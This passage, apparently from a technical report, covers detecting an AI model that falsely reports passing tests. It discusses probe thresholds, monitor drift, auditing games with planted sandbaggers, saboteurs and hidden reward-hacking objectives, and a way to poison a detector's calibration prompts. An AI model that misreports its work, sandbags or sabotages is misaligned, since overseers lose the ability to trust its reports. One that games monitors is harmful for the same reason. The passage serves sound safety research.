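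Barrett and colleagues also list the original 1 in 10,000 among the unresolved objections to their case, because they did not derive it from anything. The required rate therefore depends on a tolerance that someone chose and a frequency that nobody has measured. Writing out the case still helps, because a critic can see which numbers are missing and dispute each number separately.

The draft also requires that its safeguards not fail for the same reason, which matters to a company that wants to combine detectors. In the invented case, two detectors that each miss 30% of false reports would together miss 9% if their errors were independent, which is within the permitted 10%. If both miss the same reports, the combined miss rate is still 30%. A probe and a circuit monitor developed on the same provoking prompts may well tend to miss the same reports, so the team should measure how often this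 happens.

### Why an explanation score is not a detection rate

The circuit's 80% faithfulness score describes the average size of its effect on the assistant's preference for "passed". The miss rate is the share of false reports in real use that the detector fails to flag. A faithfulness of 80% therefore doesn't imply a miss rate of 20%, which would be twice the permitted rate.

Three hypothetical circuits could each score 80% but have very different miss rates. One produces 80% of the preference in every false report and is inactive in honest ones, so an alarm on it could catch every false report. Another produces the whole preference in 80% of false reports and none of it in the rest, so an alarm on it would miss 20%. A third is equally active in honest and false reports, so the company would have to flag nearly every report to catch the false ones, which would produce far too many false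 alarms.

Even the second circuit's miss rate would apply only to the provoking prompts. If half of the false reports in ordinary use come from long logs that never activate the circuit, the alarm will miss all of those, and its total miss rate will be about 60%. A probe that nobody understands could meet the tolerance without any explanation score if it missed only 5% of false reports in ordinary use.

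The company therefore has to measure the miss rate on natural false reports that it identified in another way, such as with the script. If the detector catches 29 out of 29, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%. To have the same confidence that it is below 1%, the company would need the detector to catch 299 out of 299. An explanation can still help the company judge whether a detector that worked on those cases will work on new ones, for example by suggesting which unusual sessions to try next.

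### When a circuit is "true enough"

Barrett and colleagues offer a way to decide how good an explanation has to be. They borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a felicitous falsehood, a simplification that is not literally true but helps people understand how something works. A safety case can't avoid such simplifications, so whoever writes one has to show that each simplification is "true enough" for the decision at hand.

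They tested this standard on four simplifications from a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming. The first was treating an AI's stealth as equivalent to a human's, and the second was assuming that oversight would work as well on AI agents as on people. The third was dividing situational awareness into three components, and the fourth was the inference that a model without stealth and awareness could not cause unacceptable harm. None of the four met the standard. Three lacked sufficient evidence, and the team had already replaced the argument that relied on the oversight assumption.

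The trial was a 12-week role-play by a small team. It did not involve circuits or test whether the method leads to better decisions. Still, the result shows that the standard can be demanding, because a plausible simplification fails without evidence that it is good enough for the purpose.

A circuit is also a simplification, because it leaves out most of the model. It is true enough if the missing parts could not change the decision. If the invented company wants to use the circuit to warn users, it needs to know what share of natural false reports occur without unusual activity in the circuit. If that share is under 10%, and honest reports seldom activate the circuit, it may be true enough for the warning even though it leaves a fifth of the measured effect unexplained.

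The same tolerance gives a different result for a repair. If the company removed the circuit and used no detector, the removal would have to prevent at least 90% of the false reports to cut serious harms from ten a year to one. On the provoking prompts, removing the circuit lowered the probability of "passed" only from about 98% to 93%. The circuit is not nearly accurate enough as an account of what needs repairing, even though its faithfulness is still 80%.

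Barrett and colleagues also ask decision-makers to record what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, a decision-maker may not know how a probe works. That gap is acceptable if the decision relies only on the probe's measured miss rate and the measurement applies to the intended use. If the company wants to argue that the probe will also work on next year's model, the decision may depend on how the probe works, in which case not knowing this would be a reason to delay.

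A team can also change the decision if its understanding is not good enough. Barrett and colleagues could not justify using the coding agent as first planned, so they changed the question to whether RobotCorp should pay for more safeguards and evidence. The invented company could keep its assistant out of medical software until it has a better detector. If only one false report in 1,000 caused serious harm in the remaining uses, the same 100 false reports would cause an average of 0.1 serious harms a year without any detector, which is within the company's tolerance. The company should still write down beforehand what "true enough" requires for each use, or it could apply the phrase to whatever circuit it has.

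## Setting the level at which a detector raises an alarm

The invented company can tolerate a detector that misses one false pass in ten. Any detector can meet that limit with a low enough alarm threshold, because a detector that flags every session misses nothing. It is harder to catch nine in ten without flagging more honest sessions than people can check.

### Turning a finding into a score

The simplest way to build a detector is to read a single feature and record its highest activation in each session. This needs few labelled examples, but any gap in the feature becomes a gap in the detector. Alternatively, engineers can collect sessions that they know to be honest or to contain a false pass, and train a probe on them. A standard probe multiplies the activations a by learned weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

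score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)).

The engineers must also choose how to combine the activations from different tokens. They can average over the session, take the highest-scoring token, or let the probe learn which tokens to weight most. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six such rules on Llama-3.3-70B and got the best results from three that use every token. Its probes needed about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors with similar accuracy, because a probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway.

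### Why rare cases produce mostly false alarms

Three rates describe a detector at a given threshold:

recall = false passes flagged / all false passes

false positive rate = honest sessions flagged / all honest sessions

precision = false passes flagged / all sessions flagged.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen false pass scores higher than a randomly chosen honest session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike precision, the curve and its area don't depend on how rare false passes are.

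The company's medical customers run ten million sessions a year, and 100 of these contain a false pass. Here is what two detectors with 90% recall would produce:

| | 1% false positive rate | 0.01% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| False passes caught | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 8% |

The first detector raises about 274 false alarms a day and the second about three. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 9 in a million.

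A false positive rate also needs a unit, such as a session or a test report. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% rate per opportunity becomes 40% for a task with ten independent opportunities. If each of the assistant's sessions contained 20 test reports and the 0.01% rate applied to each report, there would be about 20,000 false alarms a year instead of 1,000.

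Low false positive rates take a lot of data to verify. An engineer needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) independent honest cases to certify, with confidence 1 − δ, that a threshold keeps the false positive rate at or below α. At 95% confidence, a 5% rate requires 59 cases and a 0.01% rate requires about 30,000. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 cases, so the procedure set no threshold.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

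To choose a point on the curve, the company has to compare the cost of a false alarm, C_FP, with the cost of a miss, C_FN. Suppose a session has probability p of containing a false pass. Flagging it wastes C_FP if the session is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C_FP. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p·C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p·C_FN > (1 − p)·C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

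If the two errors cost the same, the company should flag sessions with more than a 50% chance of a false pass. Suppose instead that rerunning the tests costs $20 and a missed false pass costs $100,000 on average, because one in ten causes a serious harm that the company values at $1 million. The cutoff is then 20/100,020, or about 0.02%, so even a 1 in 5,000 chance of a false pass justifies rerunning the tests.

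The table shows three invented settings of a single detector.

| False positive rate | Recall | False alarms a year | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 1,000 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,020,000 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 10,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| 1% | 97% | 100,000 | $2,000,000 | $300,000 | $2,300,000 |

All three settings stay within the permitted miss rate. The 0.1% setting has the best balance between misses and false alarms, although fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real. Compared with the 0.01% setting, it adds 9,000 false alarms and catches five more false passes. That is about 1 per 1,800 extra alarms, which is better than the cutoff of 1 in 5,000. Moving from 0.1% to 1% adds 90,000 false alarms and catches only two more false passes, or 1 in 45,000, which is worse than the cutoff. The calculation assumes that people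 keep checking carefully after thousands of false alarms. If they start to ignore them, misses will be more common than the table shows.

The rule also requires p to be a calibrated probability, which means that among sessions given a p of 0.02%, about 2 in 10,000 contain a false pass. Probe scores often aren't calibrated. Engineers commonly train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 only if half of all sessions contain a false pass. In ordinary use, honest sessions outnumber false passes by about 100,000 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 100,000, or a probability of about 0.009%, which is below the cutoff. A session would need a score of about 0.95 to justify a check.

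Even this correction assumes that the scores are accurate on balanced data. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly underestimated how high the stakes were, and that calibration was particularly poor on two datasets. Without calibrated probabilities, engineers can use the scores only to rank sessions. They can then set the threshold at the score that a chosen share of honest sessions exceeds. Researchers often choose 1%. Any choice implies a trade-off between false alarms and misses, which engineers can make without stating it.

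### Deception probes at a 1% false positive rate

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested linear probes for deception. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a reproduction of their method, which trained a logistic regression on activations after layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B and scored every token of the model's responses to role-playing scenarios. Shire and Kim write in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) that the original study reported an AUROC above 0.998 on one model, measured against control responses. With the threshold set to flag 1% of those control responses, the probe caught 96% of the deceptive responses in one dataset.

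That is an impressive result, but the false positive rate applies only to the control responses. Honest answers in situations that encourage lying may be harder to tell apart from deceptive ones. The hypothetical company would also still get 100,000 false alarms a year, even with 96% recall.

Results for AI agents that use tools have been weaker. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed records of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the positive records at a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. Gao tested whether a probe could predict that an agent would carry out instructions hidden in a tool's output. The AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold set to allow a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe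 attempt. A high AUROC can therefore come almost entirely from thresholds that the company could not use because they would raise too many false alarms.

### How working systems chose their thresholds

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output, such as medical or investment advice, could have serious real-world consequences. They trained the probes on examples written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental health discussions and conversations involving tools. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

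They concluded that neither probes nor most of the language-model monitors could work alone if false alarms directly affected users. If an alarm only sends the conversation for further analysis, they thought a false-alarm rate of 20–40% could be reasonable. At that rate, the invented company would analyse two to four million honest sessions a year.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google deployed in Gemini. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted average of the error rates on their validation datasets. False alarms had a weight of 50 on ordinary prompts and 2 on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, while missed attacks had a weight of 5. The paper lists no validation dataset of those security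 questions, so the weight of 2 seems to have affected only the final test score.

These weights apply to rates, so they don't mean that one false alarm is ten times as bad as one missed attack. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, using these weights would mean treating one missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm. That ratio would change if the same weights were used on a service where attacks are more or less common.

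Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but changed it because the probes missed too many. With the original weight, the type of probe they later selected flagged 0.21% of ordinary prompts and missed 17% of short attacks. With the new weight, it flagged 0.7% and missed 9%. They reported the change and both sets of results, so readers can see how much the performance depended on the weight.

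*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's defences against attempts to bypass a model's safety training. It compares systems after calibrating each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. This calibration limits disruption to users, and the miss rate then depends on how well the detector performs within that limit.

### When the inputs change

A threshold keeps its false positive rate only if new sessions resemble the ones that engineers used to set it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of harmless instructions. A linear probe on Llama-2 then flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users. They recommend calibrating on traffic like the deployed system's and reporting recall separately for each kind of attack, because even recalibrated detectors missed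 many attacks of some kinds.

The average false-alarm rate can also be acceptable while the rate for one group of users is high. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a classifier that reads text, not activations, flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a broad knowledge test but 26% from a harder one. The invented company would need to check false alarms on its medical customers' sessions separately, since the logs of those sessions may look unusual.

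Long inputs can lead to missed attacks or false alarms, depending on how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. If it averages them over the whole session, a short harmful request barely affects the result when it comes with hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averaged this way missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, compared with 14% in short ones. Using only the highest token score avoids this dilution, but then any harmless token can trigger an alarm. One such probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts. The probe they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long ordinary prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training an older type of probe on long prompts also worked, but made training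 22 times as expensive.

No threshold can settle whether a statement made in role-play counts as a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that earlier probes failed to detect falsehoods when models played a character, and that each probe failed at least one of three tests for misleading correlations. The study counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the assistant's usual beliefs, even when it fits the character. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that one could argue fictional text isn't false, so it is unclear how a correctly calibrated detector should behave. The invented company would face this question whenever a programmer asked for a sample report in which every test passes. It has to decide whether such a report counts as a false pass before it can measure a false positive rate.

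More varied training data helps with some of these changes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes on Gemma 3 models failed on unfamiliar writing styles, but that adding more styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on new styles to about 0.98. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained its probes on 163,016 transcripts, including very long ones and some in which assistants misreported the results of earlier tool calls, a fault close to the invented assistant's. The company would still have to check the threshold on its own sessions.

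### When the model changes

Shire and Kim tested what happens when a company updates a model but keeps the old probe and threshold. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and ran the same prompts through a newer version of the model. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, most of which were between a base model and its chat version. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In a second set of nine, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two sets, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

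AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in these comparisons, because an update can shift all the scores by a similar amount without changing their order. If harmless scores follow a bell curve and 1% exceed the threshold, moving them all up by 1.3 standard deviations puts about 15% above it. A downward shift is more dangerous because it produces fewer complaints. In the one comparison where the false-alarm rate fell by more than half, between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, recall dropped from 74% to 37%.

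The invented company could notice large shifts by counting alarms. With a 0.01% false positive rate and 90% recall, it expects about three alarms a day, nearly all of them false. A fifteenfold increase in the false positive rate would produce about 41 a day. If the scores shifted down, the alarms might stop almost completely, and three days without any would otherwise happen by chance in only about one in 8,000 three-day periods. But if the detector began missing half of the false passes it used to catch, alarms would fall from about 1,090 to 1,045 a year, which could easily be chance. The company needs to test the detector regularly on known false passes to notice that change.

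Before switching to a new model, the company can also run stored honest sessions through it and compare the scores. Shire and Kim's version of this check uses the average and spread of the scores to estimate how much the false positive rate has changed. Across different layers of the models in the first set, it flagged 92% of cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases where the rate had changed that much.

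Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts returned the false positive rate to its target in all nine of the first comparisons, without new labels. But the stored prompts need protection from tampering. With 1,000 of them, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who replaces ten with high-scoring harmful prompts can raise the threshold above the scores of almost all the prompts the detector should catch. In the experiments, the detector then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. An attacker who controlled the update could also reduce recall for one kind of harm without triggering either check, but testing on a secret set of labelled harmful prompts revealed the drop.

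### One cutoff or several tiers

With a single cutoff, the company treats a session just above the threshold like one with the highest possible score. A tiered system uses two thresholds, passing sessions below the lower one, flagging those above the upper one and sending those in between to a slower, more accurate check. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of cases from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. At one setting, the combination did better than Flash alone for roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

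For the invented company, suppose the probe sends every session above its 1% setting to a language model, which reads each test log for $0.05. The probe sends 97 false passes and about 100,000 honest sessions. If the language model flags 99% of those false passes and 1% of those honest sessions, the company catches 96 false passes and has 1,000 false alarms. The yearly cost is about $425,000, made up of $5,000 for the language model, $20,000 for false alarms and $400,000 for misses. This is well below the $700,000 cost of the best single cutoff. But the language model may do poorly on the same long logs as the probe, and it can't catch the three false passes that the probe didn't send it.

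The boundaries between tiers also depend on how common real cases are. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases closest to the median score to a language model, which worked because half of their test examples were high-stakes. They warned that a deployed system should look different. In the invented company's traffic, the median session is honest, so the same rule would spend most of the money on sessions that need no check.

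Tiers can also trigger different responses, and a false alarm costs a different amount for each. Grosse reserved ending a session for features of high concern. If ending an honest session cost the company $2,000 and were its only available response, the cutoff under the cost rule would be about 2%, roughly a hundred times the cutoff for rerunning the tests.

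## Testing a cutoff on models with known faults

The invented company can test its detector on false passes that a script has found, but no script can find a fault like a secret objective, and a company may have no confirmed examples of one. Researchers therefore train models to have the fault, called model organisms, and similar models without it. They then ask someone who doesn't know which is which to apply the method. If no cutoff separates the two groups, the company has no evidence that the method detects the fault.

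### What a blind test can settle

Suppose the company trains ten copies of its assistant. Five learn to report false passes whenever a file contains a certain comment, and five get the same amount of training on similar sessions with honest reports. The honest copies need this training because otherwise a method that reacts to any extra training would look like a fault detector. An auditor who doesn't know the labels gives each copy a suspicion score from 0 to 1. These scores are invented:

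| Copies | Scores |
|---|---|
| Trained to report false passes | 0.92, 0.81, 0.77, 0.63, 0.41 |
| Trained to report honestly | 0.48, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.09 |

A cutoff of 0.55 catches four of the five faulty copies and flags no honest ones, while a cutoff of 0.35 catches all five but also flags an honest copy. Every cutoff between 0.48 and 0.63 gives the same result as 0.55, so the test provides no reason to prefer 0.50 to 0.60. The company has to measure the error rates on new copies, since it picked the cutoff to suit these ten.

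The team could use the same copies to test an explanation cutoff. It knows that the comment triggers the false passes, so it can check whether circuits that score above 80% lead researchers to the comment more often than lower-scoring circuits do. If they don't, the 80% cutoff is useless. The main auditing tests since 2025 have measured whether an auditor finds the planted fault at all, so they are better evidence about detection than about explanation scores.

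### Auditing games

In 2025, Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. Teams who did not know this then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Because the exercise used only one model, which was faulty, it couldn't show how often auditors would wrongly judge a sound model faulty. The teams also couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

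Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can play the same game repeatedly. One agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many copies of the agent and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended heavily on interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data, though an outside auditor might have neither. Another agent wrote tests for a named behaviour, and in 88% of runs these tests distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. A third searched for unspecified problems and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

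Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute made the game harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by including harmless models designed to look like sandbaggers. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during tests. A red team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It gave three others harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives. In the first phase, a blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It found one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models, but it still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

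Probes for deception correctly identified one sandbagger on many of the tests, but the models' quirks also caused false alarms. A cutoff set using ordinary honest models would probably have produced more false positives than expected. Training on one correct answer from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

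Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had more success with easier targets. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and included two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to examine the results. He put the chance that a model would try to sabotage the company above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models, so he classified all five correctly.

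The agent's own report and average scores revealed only one of the saboteurs. The averages for the other two did not stand out because the benign versions also misbehaved fairly often, and the auditor found those two by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Comparing the scores with those of the commercial Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have exposed all three saboteurs, but the two benign versions also scored clearly worse than the commercial model. A company that set its cutoff against that model might therefore mistake some effects of extra training for sabotage.

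Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of faults by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained two versions of each behaviour, one on example conversations and the other on documents describing a model that behaves that way. They then trained each version not to confess, using two methods separately, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

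With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Feature dictionaries helped little overall, but for one model that was critical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. In that case, the dictionary showed active features for regulation and AI governance.

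One of the planted behaviours resembles the invented assistant's fault. Given a programming problem it can't solve, the model writes code that returns the expected answers to the test cases and presents this as a complete solution. The dictionary revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents asked general coding questions and usually missed the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues found several cases like this, where a tool supplied relevant evidence but the agent didn't work out what it meant. A test of a detector alone can therefore overstate how well the whole audit will work. AuditBench has no fault-free models, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

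### An internal signal at 5% bad data

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, compares faulty models with closely matched sound ones. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. For example, after training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4o on incorrect answers in nine domains, including health, law and computer code, and matched versions on correct answers.

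They passed activations from before and after this training through a dictionary with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their average activation rose on 44 prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. They then strengthened each of 1,000 top-ranked features in the original model, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent. The strongest feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

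The increase in this feature's activation perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the domains the researchers examined. They had already used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features, so this was not a fully independent test. However, they report that any one misaligned model was enough to rank the most relevant features at the top, so the result probably doesn't depend on choosing a feature to suit all nine.

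Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad answers in a training set of 6,000. Misaligned behaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, and when 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic-persona feature rose substantially at 5%, where the models still scored 0% on the behavioural test. In this experiment, the internal signal therefore appeared at a lower share of bad data than the behavioural fault did. The experiment compared models trained on different mixtures and did not follow one model as it gradually went wrong.

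A cutoff low enough to flag the 5% models produces false alarms if the standard is the behavioural test, but gives a useful early warning if the standard is whether more of the same data would cause misalignment. The activations don't determine which standard to use. A company that wants to inspect its training data could reasonably choose the lower cutoff, since checking a dataset costs much less than withdrawing a model.

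Later work supports the claim that such features influence behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after misalignment training. Features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas (characters that users tell a model to adopt to get around its safety training) became stronger. Steering single features raised misalignment rates to as much as 62% in aligned models and lowered them almost to their original levels in misaligned ones.

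Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was fairly easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grading model could detect it, and the extra training was brief and narrow. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the prompts designed to reveal the fault, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. That is encouraging for finding unknown faults, but someone would have to recognise which of the 100 features mattered.

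### How many faulty models a test needs

Suppose a method detects a share p of all faulty models. The chance that it catches n out of n is pⁿ, provided that the models are independent and represent the faults of interest. The lowest detection rate compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.05:

p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Faulty models, all caught | Lowest compatible detection rate |
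|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught all three faulty models, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. He also cleared both benign models, but by the same calculation the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%. The auditor may be much better than these limits suggest, but five models are too few to show it. Taylor and colleagues say they can't give statistical guarantees with ten models and one blue team.

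As with natural false reports, the invented company's permitted miss rate of 10% requires the method to catch all 29 of 29 faulty models, or 45 of 46 if it misses one. But each trial now requires training another model and auditing it blind. The first phase of the sandbagging game took 160 person-hours for five models. At that rate, 29 faulty models would take about 930 person-hours, not counting any honest models.

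Repeated audits of one model are no substitute for tests on more kinds of fault. AuditBench ran each set of tools 896 times, but on only 14 behaviours in one base model. For generalising to new kinds of fault, the sample size is closer to 14 than to 896. Even if a tool had caught all 14 behaviours every time, the lower limit on its detection rate for new behaviours would be 81%. Likewise, the four human teams at Anthropic made four attempts to find one fault.

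All these figures depend on the planted faults being a fair sample of the ones that real training produces. Nobody can show that they are, because nobody has a list of real faults to sample from. For example, the invented company could train 29 copies that report false passes in response to 29 different comments, and catch every one. It could then state with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of such copies, but it would have learned nothing about how well it detects false passes caused by long logs.

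### Whether planted faults are easier to find

Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces in its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues, who showed that such training changes a small, interpretable part of what a model represents. A fault that emerged gradually over long and varied training might be more widely spread and harder to detect. Research on emergent misalignment raises a similar doubt. OpenAI's researchers mostly used AI-written answers, and human-written data produced broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. Vetter and colleagues likewise concluded that text on relevant subjects isn't enough, and that the structure of the responses or the wording typical of AI models plays an important part.

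AuditBench shows how much the way a fault is planted can matter. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents and had milder training against confessing it. The agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Interpretability tools raised the success rate on the easiest type from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3 or 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. A researcher who had built only the easiest type would have concluded that these tools help.

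Planted faults could also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the sandbagging directly into the models, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that developed the behaviour on its own might reveal its strategy in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to resist the auditors. In his sketch for Anthropic, Grosse worried that a red team could make the game unrealistically difficult by planting a backdoor that works only in a very specific situation.

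A company can reasonably plant faults using several methods, and a cautious one would rely on the worst result instead of the average. If a cutoff catches 95% of the models trained on documents and 60% of those trained on conversations, the company has no good reason to expect better than 60% on a natural fault. The rate could be even lower, since natural faults may be harder to detect than any the company planted.

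### What counts as passing

Taylor and colleagues set the conditions for a blue team win before the game began. The team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every model that was sandbagging and no more than 50% to every model that wasn't. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each model the team accused at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. These conditions are clear, but a company might not want to release a model that its auditors think has a 50% chance of hiding its abilities. AuditBench has a looser standard of one correct guess in ten. That suits a search for leads, but an audit that reported nine nonexistent faults along with a real one would be hard to act on.

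Grosse asked what to conclude if the red team wins one round, and the blue team then improves its method and wins all the rest. The later wins are weaker evidence for the method if the new models resemble the one that exposed the weakness. Good model organisms are difficult to make, so they may not vary much, and a blue team can adapt its method to them even without learning how the red team made them. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem with its auditing agents, which it developed and tested on the same game.

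The usual remedy is to hold back some models for a final test. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 models covering six of the behaviours, all given the milder training against confession. The invented company could go further by settling its method and cutoff first, then having a separate team build new faulty and honest copies, and counting only the results on those. If it changed the method after a failure, it would have to restart the count. This is expensive, and a company under pressure to release a model would be tempted to count the earlier successes too.

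### When nobody can be sure that a model is deceiving

A blind test also needs correct labels. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a Google DeepMind paper, argues that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. It compares weaker forms of deception to a stick insect misleading predators through its body shape, or an opossum playing dead by instinct. A poker player's bluff is strategic because the player means to give an opponent a false belief.

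A model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger phrase may be acting on reflex, like an opossum playing dead. The copies of the invented assistant that falsely report that tests passed after a certain comment may also have learned a reflex, without any aim of misleading the programmer. If so, a cutoff that separates these copies from honest ones might miss an assistant that plans its lies.

Role-play causes a different labelling problem. In one test scenario, a model plays a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, it often suggested people who work on AI safety. So it is unclear whether the false answer was an attempt to deceive anyone.

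A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini had probably come to believe this, in which case its false claim was not a lie.

One reply is to define the fault by behaviour. Taylor and colleagues required every sandbagger to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given the password. Anyone can check this without deciding what the model intends. The invented company can do the same by defining a false pass as a report that contradicts the test log. This is enough for many faults, and the DeepMind researchers agree that developers can often measure and correct non-strategic behaviour, such as flattery, without deciding whether to call it deception. But they want a deception detector for models that try to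 defeat behavioural tests, where intention matters.

Experiments can provide some evidence about intention. The DeepMind researchers suggest changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes as it would if the model were acting strategically. For instance, the hypothetical team could tell the assistant that the programmer will rerun every test. If the assistant still reports false passes, they look more like a reflex. If it stops only when someone could catch it, strategy becomes more plausible, though it may simply have learned to be careful when people mention checking. Fine-tuned model organisms have the same problem, because researchers know what they trained the model to do but not what it believes or wants.

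### Testing on faults that nobody planted

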